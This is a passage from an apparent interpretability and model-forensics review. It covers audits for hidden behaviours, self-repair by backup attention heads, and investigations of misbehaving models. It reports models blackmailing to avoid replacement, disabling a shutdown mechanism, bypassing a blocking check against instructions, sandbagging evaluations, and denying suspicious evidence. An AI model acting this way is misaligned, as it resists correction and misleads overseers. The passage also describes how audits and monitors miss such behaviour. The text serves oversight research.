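Earlier audits had given more encouraging results. In one, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it and half from example conversations. All were then trained not to confess, with either a weaker or a stronger method.

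Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 40.2% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Adding a tool that read or altered the model's activity raised this to 46.9% on average. The investigator found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs without a tool, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. The sparse autoencoder's features pointed the investigator towards AI policy.

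The internal tools did not help on the other models. On models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training against confession, the investigator's average success stayed at about 34% with or without the tools. On those with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

Karvonen and colleagues think an implanted quirk is easier to find because it leaves signs inside the model that don't fit the conversation. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a certain word secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation. The secret word is likely to be among them. When Gemma misreads "max" and "min", there are no such signs because the cause is already in the prompt, so the auditor has to find out which of its hundreds of words mattered.

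Training that implants one narrow behaviour may also make the auditor's task artificially easy. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a problem that developed during ordinary training might be more spread out. A tool's success on implanted quirks is therefore weak evidence that it will explain why a widely used model behaved badly.

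The elicitation confounder affects these audits too. The best tools in *AuditBench* used a second AI to write many varied prompts and did not examine the model's internals. The most successful one gave the model unfinished text to complete, without the usual chat format, and raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. In a later recap of *Pando*, one of its authors objects that the tools in *AuditBench* had unequal resources. An automated prompting agent called Petri had a large budget, while the sparse autoencoder's results came from a fixed set of 50 prompts. The criticism is fair, but even with its large budget Petri did worse than ordinary chat, at 30.9%.

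The investigator sometimes missed a hidden behaviour even when a tool had found the right evidence. One such behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Because a tool's failure in an audit may be partly the investigator's, the direct analysis of scores in *Pando* is useful.

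### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to say whether an edit to a prompt they had answered would change their behaviour. The training used tens of thousands of claims about such edits. On new claims, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

Training also improved the models' predictions about planted hints, such as a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a dispute, although it had included no such hints. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in every case that removing the user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model improved less, and correctly predicted only 11% of the changes.

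This doesn't show that the models learned to observe their own workings. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. The models may have learned what usually influences a model like Qwen, as an outside auditor could.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. On new investigations, the explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones, because they often described specific effects confidently but incorrectly. An overseer who already predicts the model well could become less accurate after reading them.

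### Questions that no edit can answer

Anyone who could run the models could have answered the questions in both *Pando* and CHIVE without any internal tool. While working on *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours looking for better methods. The agent proposed changing the input fields to see what the model would do, but they told it this was against the rules. Its best method within the rules beat RelP by only one or two points.

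Karvonen and colleagues let their predictors read the model's activity but not change it, because activation patching would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictors had to guess. Their result therefore isn't evidence against patching, and they didn't test gradients or RelP. They defend the prediction task as a stand-in for cases where nobody can make a clean edit, such as finding out whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. A tool deserves less trust in such cases if it can't help when the answer is known.

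The stand-in is imperfect because most of the behaviours that CHIVE finds are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and a model may represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly than the reason for a coding mistake. Developers also use these tools to investigate what a model believed, but claims about beliefs often suggest a cause as well. For example, a report that a model regarded its way around a permission check as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have used it had it believed otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them.

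The models in *Pando* have only two billion parameters, and their rules use at most four fields. Each field matches a few words in the prompt, which makes scores for individual words unusually easy to use. The *Pando* recap therefore describes the negative results as more reliable than the positive ones. However, the researchers hadn't adapted the sparse autoencoders or circuit tracer to the newly trained models, and doing so might improve those tools' results.

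The case for activation-reading tools would be much stronger if one of them helped a predictor reach a clearly higher AUROC on CHIVE's claims than it reaches from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training the tools on their data, or trying methods that also use the model's weights or trace its circuits. If RelP or attribution graphs succeeded where the three tools failed, the three tools probably failed because they don't link features to the output.

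A fair test of contribution explanations would need different questions. Researchers could train pairs of models that make identical decisions by different routes, like the server agent that reads the log first and the one that checks the disk first. They could then ask auditors which route produced a given decision, which editing the prompt couldn't reveal because both models would decide the same way. If complete contribution scores or attribution graphs let auditors answer reliably while gradients didn't, the ranking in *Pando* would no longer be a reason to prefer sensitivity explanations for that kind of question.

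## Whether removing a component reveals its role when a backup exists

When a network contains a backup for a component, removing that component may change the output very little even if the component produced it, because the backup can take over. This counts against sensitivity explanations, just as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues counts against contribution explanations.

Suppose the server agent deletes the log whenever its score for doing so is above 2. One attention head, the main head, adds 3 points to that score. A backup head adds nothing in this run, but would add 2.5 points if the main head were removed. A third head has nothing to do with the decision.

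| | Main head | Backup head | Uninvolved head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score in this run | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the score on removing this head alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall on removing it while holding the other heads at their original activity | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall on removing it after the main head has gone | – | 2.5 | 0 |

An overseer who removes only the main head sees the score fall from 3 to 2.5. The agent still deletes the log, so the overseer may conclude that the head contributed little to the deletion. The contribution scores correctly attribute the deletion entirely to the main head, but they don't distinguish the backup from the uninvolved head. If a developer relied on them and disabled the main head, the agent would keep deleting logs.

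### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller describes two problems with tests that change one component at a time, one of which is that they miss redundant causes. These causes may act together, as in Model A, or one may be a backup for another. Some researchers would accept missing a few components in a network of thousands. Mueller replies that networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case researchers would keep missing the causes of the same kinds of behaviour.

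The other problem is that the last event in a chain doesn't always depend on the first, even when each event depends on the one before it. In an example of Hall's, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been in no danger. Yet by Lewis's rule about chains, the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

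The same thing can happen in a network. A component that recognises the mistake in the log might activate two others, one that adds 2 points to the score for deletion and one that subtracts 2. Both links would be strong, but removing the first component would leave the score unchanged.

An overseer who keeps only the components that change the output will therefore miss some of the steps that led to it. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but nothing that fed into it, because their method kept only features that changed the final output. Mueller looked for whatever changed the list feature's activity, and found features that detect single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Keeping every such local link would make the graph too large to read, so Mueller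 recommends keeping some of them.

Suppose component B depends on component A, and component C depends on B. C then also depends on A if all the influence passes through one point and A can set that point to any value. Mueller sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks among single neurons or attention heads.

### The heads that complete a name

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the model's ability to predict this to 26 heads. Nine help detect that one name appears twice. Four use that information to steer later heads away from "John", and three main heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Two heads make the right name less likely, and the remaining eight are backups.

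In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, so an overseer relying on this test would credit them with about a tenth of it. But the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

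Researchers call this self-repair. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found it in another language model by removing whole layers, and named it the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. Later work traced part of it to the rescaling before the model's last step, and part to neurons that normally erase some of an earlier attention head's signal and erase less when that signal is gone.

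Self-repair also explains exactly how far a direct contribution can differ from the effect of a removal. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use the identity

fall in the margin = direct contribution removed − repair.

When the ten heads that contributed most to the right name were removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, the rest of the network made up for 0.97 points of the loss. About 0.51 came from other components that contributed more, 0.32 from heads that suppressed the right name less than before, and the rest from rescaling.

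### Patching in both directions

The result of activation patching can depend on which of its two prompts the researcher starts from. For the name task, the alternative prompt might replace the second "John" with a third name, so that no name appears twice.

Noising runs the model on the original prompt but gives one component the activity it has on the alternative prompt. The fall in the margin shows how necessary that component was. Denoising runs the model on the alternative prompt but gives the component its activity from the original prompt. The rise in the margin shows how much of the margin that component can restore by itself.

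Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. In Model A and the product a·b, the Shapley value of 1/2 is the average of the two results, so an overseer who reports them separately keeps information that is lost in the average.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the noising result minus the denoising result an interaction. They prove that it is zero if the later layers respond linearly over the range between the two prompts. The interaction was large in GPT-2 small. Denoising the strongest name mover restored 2.58 points of the margin, but noising it reduced the margin by only 0.29. The head ranked first among the heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

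The two rankings of heads correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. On the name task, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and on a task about years in GPT-2 XL it was as low as 0.10. Similar prompts therefore make the two directions agree, but they can also hide heads. When the alternative prompt only swapped the names, some of the heads that help detect the repetition dropped out of the top 26 under noising.

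Denoising can also miss components that matter. The nine heads that help detect a repeated name all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising, because the alternative prompt has no repeated name for them to detect. Denoising would also miss the server agent's backup head. That head was idle in the original run, so restoring its original activity would not help restore the original output.

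Four of GPT-2's eight "backups" behave much like name movers. Three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so those three seem to contribute all along. Other backups changed when the name movers were removed. The effect of one grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

### Holding the backups at their original values

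An overseer who knows which component is the backup can hold it at its original value, as in the Halpern-Pearl test. Removing the main head then shows its full effect of 3 points. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, build this into activation patching and call the held components witnesses. A witness must lie downstream of the patched component, and it keeps the value it had on whichever prompt the run started from, so it cannot compensate.

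On GPT-2's name task, witnesses reversed the ranking:

| | Name movers | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noising | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Noising with witnesses | 1.16 | 0.60 |

An overseer who used ordinary noising would have concluded that the backups contributed most to the output. With witnesses, the name movers rank highest, as the original study of the circuit would suggest.

Overseers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so the researchers average over many choices of witnesses. Averaging takes too many runs in a large model, so they trained a search method, JuntaLearner, to find sets of heads that matter together. It starts by patching large sets and gradually narrows them.

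JuntaLearner was tested on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The three measures were how much of a task's performance is lost when the chosen heads are removed, how much survives when all the others are patched, and how specific the damage is to that task. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65, 0.59 and 0.48. Ordinary noising of one head at a time, the simplest method, averaged 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. JuntaLearner's main advantage on Llama was speed, since it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

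The settings that produced those averages used no witnesses, so the improvement over single heads came from searching over sets of heads. Holding every eligible witness fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the damage more specific to the task but lowered the other two scores.

This is weaker evidence against witnesses than it seems. All three measures let the rest of the network respond freely to each removal, so a method scores well by finding heads whose removal changes the behaviour, whereas witnesses are meant to find the heads that produced it. To test witnesses fairly on Llama, researchers would need to know which heads produced the behaviour. The closest they have to a known answer in any real language model is still GPT-2's name circuit.

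### Finding a backup that has not acted yet

Holding a backup's activity fixed exposes the main head's role but doesn't reveal an idle backup. Gong and colleagues prove that studying the intact network more closely may not help. They construct a backup and an irrelevant part that match in their activity, in the gradient of the output with respect to them, and in the effect of removing each alone. Any score calculated from these measurements must rate the two alike. Yet once the main component is gone, only the backup changes the output when it is removed too.

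Their own method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice:

score = effect of removing it after the main components − effect of removing it from the intact network.

For the server agent, the backup head scores 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 and the uninvolved head scores 0. A component that matters equally in both conditions also scores 0, however important it is. The method needs two tests per candidate instead of a test for every set, but the overseer must first specify the main components.

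Gong and colleagues took the three name movers in GPT-2's name task as given and ranked the other 141 heads. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't one.

| What the ranking used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method on the intact network | 0.665 |
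| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Difference between the two removals (co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The result depended on removing the right heads. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the AUROC fell to about 0.40. With the name movers removed, freezing the eight heads that co-ablation ranked highest lowered the margin by 0.90 points. Freezing random sets of eight heads lowered it by 0.27 points on average, though that figure varied a lot.

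The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve further tests on different groups of heads, co-ablation scores correlated positively with a separate measure of each head's role in repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, the heads selected by co-ablation completed a circuit for repeated text better than random heads did. They also did better than each model's next-best heads for that job, a stronger comparison, on five of the eight.

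The proof also concerns a perfectly idle backup, but GPT-2's backups aren't idle. This may be why measurements of the intact network did somewhat better than chance at finding them.

### Whether backups switch on at all

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a component that seems to switch on as a backup is usually a counterweight. They say it already opposes the main component in the intact network, and removing the main component only releases it.

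To test this, they turned the main signal down in steps. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters judged whether statements were true, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. The setting λ ran from 1, where the main neurons kept their own activity, to −1, where they had their activity on the partner statement. A backup that switches on should do nothing new until λ falls below some level. Instead, the components' contributions followed roughly straight lines,

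contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes at λ = 0 and γ is how strongly it responds to the main signal. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components tested, and negative for 52 of those, which makes them counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

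If this is right, an overseer could use contribution scores to identify many backups in advance, because a component that pushes against the output has a negative contribution. This would not identify all of them. With own = 2 and γ = −2, a component contributes 0 in the intact network and 2 when the main signal is halfway to its opposite, so it looks exactly like an idle backup. An overseer could also check the model's weights, since Ahmad and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the size of γ and how closely a component's incoming weights match what the main neurons write.

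They tested true-or-false verdicts and, in GPT-2, the name task. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the account. The GPT-2 backup that went from hurting to helping looks like one of their counterweights. The results don't rule out that some components really do switch on in longer or more complicated behaviour.

Self-repair may also matter less in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports an experiment that removed heads whose direct contributions to the right name added up to 0.5 points. The smaller model, Pythia-410M, recovered slightly more than the entire loss, while the larger Pythia-12B was still missing about 0.38 points. Before the removal, the smaller model had been suppressing the right name by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so it could recover much more by reducing that suppression. A second family of models showed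 the same trend.

This result is encouraging for the use of single removals, but 12 billion parameters is small by current standards and the experiment covers only one task. The disagreement between noising and denoising did not shrink in the larger GPT-2 models. Repair is also only one kind of interaction between components, so less repair doesn't guarantee that single removals reveal what each component does.

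### How far the rankings agree

Direct contributions and patching can rank components in almost opposite orders. *reward-lens* (2026) compares the two methods in reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it. Across six comparisons, no rank correlation was above 0.3 and three were negative. In one comparison, the last three feed-forward blocks had the largest direct contributions, while patching had its largest effects in the first two layers. Much of this difference comes from chains, because everything the later layers do depends on the first ones, and direct contributions leave out such indirect effects.

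Even sensitivity methods can agree poorly with one another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared activation patching with attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate it, in two models that control robots. The rank correlation between the methods was 0.97 in one model. In the other it was 0.25, even after the researchers excluded the type of instruction change that attribution patching handled worst. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that one of the GPT-2 heads that detect the repeated name ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching.

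Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradient scores with ablation in small tasks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for reversing a sequence and 0.27 for sorting one. Ye attributes the mismatch to gradient scores being too high for components in early layers, since removing any one of them seems to have little effect. But removing those components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from the single removals, so the single-removal scores were also inaccurate, because they understated the components' importance.

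Two methods can disagree more about one task than a single method does about two tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared relevance patching with a method based on integrated gradients in five models. The average rank correlation between the two methods was 0.36. For the same task, their sets of components had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the share of components in either set that appear in both. The integrated-gradients sets for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, mostly because they contained the same feed-forward blocks. Removing a task's own set lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did.

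Arora and colleagues found that their method and the weaker gradient methods gave different results for feed-forward blocks but not for attention heads. They also found that the stronger methods gave rankings close to those from patching one component at a time. An overseer therefore has more reason to trust a ranking of heads than one that includes both heads and blocks.

### When a developer tries a repair

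Suppose the overseer reports that the main head produced the deletion, and a developer wants to prevent another. Defenders of sensitivity explanations can fairly say that removing only the main head answered the developer's question, because it showed that the agent would still delete logs with that head disabled. But it would be wrong to infer that the head played no part in the original deletion, since a backup can produce the same output when the head is removed.

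The contribution score avoids that mistake but is a poor guide to the repair, because it can leave out a backup that would produce the same output once the original component is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* similarly argues that the components in a circuit that can support a behaviour may not be the ones a developer has to remove to stop it.

Removing more components doesn't reliably solve this problem either. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patching the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 points, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads favored the right name while the circuit was working, but pushed towards the wrong name once the circuit was patched. A developer who disabled only the circuit would therefore also have changed the effect of the other heads.

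An overseer can do better by using contributions and removals together. They could score the contributions, remove the leading components, and score the contributions again to see which have grown. On the name task, Gong and colleagues found that this approach identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.971, higher than that of their own method, co-ablation. That was an easy test, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups in much the same way. This approach also requires the overseer to know which outputs to compare, such as "Mary" and "John", whereas co-ablation doesn't.

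Direct contributions can also shorten the list of components to test. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied how Pythia-410M's choice between two answers shifts as one symbol becomes more common in the prompt. They used direct contributions to choose 192 of the model's 384 attention heads, then tested those individually and kept 48. From these they built sets of up to 12 heads, choosing each new head by its combined effect with those already in the set. Removing the final sets eliminated between 66% and 92% of the shift. On ordinary-language questions about which of two claims had more reports behind it, removing eight heads chosen this way lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

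This procedure suits cases where the important heads contribute directly. The first stage could exclude an idle backup, so the overseer should score the heads again after removing the final set.

### What would show how common this is

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks such as completing names, adding numbers and choosing verb forms, where researchers can write matching prompts and measure the next word. None of the studies tests whether the components behind deception or concealment have backups. The name circuit shows that backups can exist, but not how often an overseer of a large agent would encounter one.

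Researchers could survey many behaviours to test whether removing a component reveals its role when a backup exists. They could start with the 56 models in *AuditBench*, whose hidden behaviours are known, and add behaviours that developed in ordinary training, such as cheating on code tests. For each behaviour, they would use one set of prompts to find the components that contribute most. On a second set, they would remove those components one at a time, then all together, and then one at a time while holding the others at their original values.

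The most useful figure would be the damage from joint removal divided by the sum of the damage from single removals. This ratio is 1 if the effects add up. Gong and colleagues found a ratio of 1.9 for GPT-2's name movers and backups, and the corresponding figure in Ye's experiment was 14. If the ratio were close to 1 for most behaviours, and holding the other components fixed during a removal made little difference, that would suggest backups are rare enough for single removals to be a reasonable first test. If the ratio were often 2 or more, an overseer could not treat a small effect from a single removal as evidence that the component was uninvolved.

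The survey would need models of very different sizes, since repair was smaller at 12 billion parameters than at 410 million. It would also have to measure whole actions, because an agent that has lost one way of deleting a log might delete it a few steps later, much as a deleted step of written reasoning can reappear further on. It would need to report results for implanted behaviours separately, because narrow training may leave them with fewer backups.

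Finally, the researchers should attempt the repair by disabling the components that each method identifies, running the agent on new tasks, and counting how often the behaviour returns. If it returned more often after repairs based on contributions than after repairs based on co-ablation, idle backups would be a likely reason, and the overseer would know to look for them before declaring the agent fixed.

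## What investigators of misbehaving models needed to know

Investigators of a misbehaving model usually start with a transcript of what it wrote and did. They want to know why it misbehaved and whether it will do so again. So far, they have answered both questions mainly with sensitivity explanations. They change the prompt or the model's written reasoning, run the model again, and count how often it still misbehaves. This was enough in some cases, but in others they learned what would have stopped the behaviour and concluded too quickly that they knew what had produced it.

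### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail. In one test, a model works for a simulated company that plans to replace it, and learns that an executive is having an affair. Models often threatened to expose the affair, apparently to avoid being replaced. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour.

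Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the models' statements about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," led to the blackmail. They collected 20 chains of thought from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. For each sentence, they had the model rewrite everything from that point 100 times. Another language model sorted the endings into six classes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

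The resampling method comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which studied a small reasoning model on hard maths problems. Earlier researchers had interrupted a model after each sentence and forced it to answer, which roughly shows which steps produced the result. Calculations mattered most by that measure, because the forced answer changes when the model works something out. But a model that has chosen a plan may be bound to do the calculation sooner or later. Resampling keeps the text before a sentence, lets the model write something different in its place, and compares the final answers. This roughly shows where a different step would have changed the result. By this measure, the most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan or doubted its earlier work.

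Resampling has the same trouble with backups as ablation does inside a network. If the model loses a sentence about survival, it may express the same idea three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again whenever the idea came back. They call the number of rounds needed before it stayed away its resilience. They then measured

importance = KL(outcomes when the idea never returns ‖ outcomes with the sentence in place).

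KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If outcome k has probability P(k) in the first set and Q(k) in the second, the divergence is the sum of P(k) · ln[P(k)/Q(k)] over all outcomes, and it is 0 when the two sets are identical.

The divergence for sentences about self-preservation was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two possible outcomes and blackmail happened about half the time, that would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points. By comparison, a rise from 50% to 80% would give a divergence of 0.19. Self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove in all four models, taking about one to four rounds. Sentences that stated a plan, such as emailing Kyle that his affair would come out, were harder to remove and had larger effects. This difference appeared only when the idea had to stay absent, since every kind of sentence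 seemed about equally important with ordinary resampling.

### Whether the motive is cleared along with the sentence

Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes, and their results support this. They also say the results challenge the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. That is a larger claim, because the threat of replacement stayed in the prompt throughout. A model could plan to threaten Kyle to avoid replacement without ever writing that it wanted to survive.

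Another of their experiments shows that information a model never mentions can still influence its reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where the hinted answer was wrong. They chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied the beginning of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more of the original reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small steps. For example, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. A threat of replacement might influence a plan in the same way.

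Aditya and Gerson, who investigated suspicious behaviour in several models, describe a case in which a fact seems to have influenced a model's answers mostly by means other than the model's sentences about it. While taking a maths test, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier instance of itself, saying it had made the questions too easy in order to keep evaluators from assessing models for use in autonomous weapons. When the evaluators then asked whether anything was suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs. When the note instead described tampering by a whistleblowing employee, the rate was 7.4%. But when the researchers kept the original note and repeatedly resampled R1's sentences about the earlier instance to remove them, the rate fell only to 33.0%. Removing the sentences had about a third of the effect of changing the fact they referred to. The comparison is rough, since an employee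 differs from an earlier instance in several ways, but it is a good reason not to treat a sentence as a stand-in for a motive.

To test the motive for blackmail, an investigator has to change the threat itself. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) did this in 11 other settings with 23 models, and also tested 11 other changes. The threat had less effect than the four most influential changes, which were giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and those of humans, discouraging actions humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult humans. This is some evidence that fear of replacement isn't the main cause of such behaviour, though few of the settings resembled the blackmail scenario.

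A contribution explanation could have helped with the blackmail case, and resampling can provide one. In a separate study of how a model judges job applicants, Macar and colleagues measured how much the chance of an interview changed after each sentence of the model's reasoning. Along a single chain of thought, these changes add up to the final outcome minus the chance before the reasoning began, so they satisfy completeness. Suppose the chance of blackmail is 40% at the start, 45% after a sentence about survival, 90% after a plan, and 100% at the end. The contributions are then 5 points for the survival sentence, 45 for the plan and 10 for the rest, which shows where this run turned towards blackmail. But the threat in the prompt gets no contribution, because it is already part of the baseline.

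### Finding out why an email contained a warning

Researchers now call this kind of investigation model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026) illustrates the need for it with the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the system faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter. The essay calls a harmful act a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knowingly went against the user's intent. It lists ten cases in which investigators found a benign explanation for alarming behaviour.

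The field's original name was model incrimination. *Model Incrimination*, the paper that introduced it, presents six settings in which models do something worrying. In its protocol, investigators first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test these by changing the setting. Because nobody knows the model's true motive, they accept an explanation only when several independent experiments support it.

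In an investigation by Aditya and Gerson, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had to improve an email asking for investment in a drone company. It found a legal review among the company's files saying that the main client was a security agency using the product to track ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email. The researchers then changed who would receive the email.

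| Recipient | Runs in which Kimi disclosed the problem |
|---|---|
| Board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| Company considering a takeover | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Licence regulator | 23% |
| Internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

Aditya and Gerson conclude that Kimi was protecting people who might lose money. They argue that the rates would have been more even if it had simply objected to the surveillance. The table rules out a uniform objection, but changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose. A model might object strongly to the surveillance and still think that an internal legal document should go to the board and not to a reporter.

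Other edits showed that Kimi's behavior depended on several concerns. Replacing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several concerns together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden, on its own, lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%. Once they had removed the other main concerns, including a sign that the company was misleading investors, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%.

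The country had mattered from the start, but the other reasons hid its effect, much as each input of Model A hides the other's. A contribution explanation would have helped here, because Shapley values would have given the country credit without anyone having to guess which concerns to remove first. Calculating them for six factors takes 64 versions of the prompt, which is practical for a single email.

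Kimi's own account would have been a poor substitute. When it had to justify its changes to the email, it cited protecting investors in every run that contained a warning, the law in 97% of them, and ethics in 84%. Ethics had the largest effect, judging by the edits, but when the researchers asked Kimi to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first.

### Conflicting instructions and cut corners

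The shutdown case is simpler. Models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts how Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated this apparent self-preservation and found that the models were unsure whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when the prompt specified that the shutdown instruction took priority.

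This edit helps distinguish the two explanations. A confused model should comply once the instruction is clear, while a model with a preference for survival still has a reason to resist. A contribution explanation might have attributed the behavior partly to each of the two instructions, but the overseer mainly needed to know whether the model would obey a clear one. The models might still have a weak preference for survival that affects them only when their instructions are ambiguous. An overseer can tolerate that more easily than a preference that overrides a direct instruction.

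In another case from the essay, misunderstanding did not explain a model's misbehavior. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software and save the change. The software already contained many errors, so the check blocked Kimi from saving. In 13% of runs Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions, and it often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It cheated less when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

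It was harder to tell whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model that knew this to choose a narrow review more often after cheating. They never saw this happen, but they don't treat the result as proof that Kimi didn't know. Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. Investigators needed to know whether this knowledge was active while Kimi cheated. An attribution graph could help if it showed something like "the user will object" counting against the workaround in a run where Kimi used it anyway.

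### Whether confusion explains o3's low scores

Investigators disagree about a test in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately scored badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In the test, a model answers arithmetic questions and finds a document saying that if it scores above 50%, the developers will not deploy it and will train it to lose the skill. DeepSeek R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%.

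Aditya and Gerson noticed that R1's reasoning was full of uncertainty about what the user wanted. R1 often took the document as a request to do badly. They tried two sets of edits to remove this confusion without telling the model to do its best. In one, they cut a sentence about deployment, marked the section on consequences as for developers only, and lengthened the document. In the other, they moved the consequences into a log of changes that listed that section as removed. Sandbagging fell to 4.2% in R1 and to 0% in o3. They concluded that confusion explained nearly all the sandbagging in both models, though they were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

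A critic who knew the evidence on o3 well made three objections. First, some combination of edits will almost always make a misbehaviour disappear. Second, other experiments had indicated that o3 sought deployment, so an investigation that relied on these edits would have wrongly cleared it. Third, models can convince themselves that the user wants the misbehaviour, in which case signs of confusion are weak evidence of innocence.

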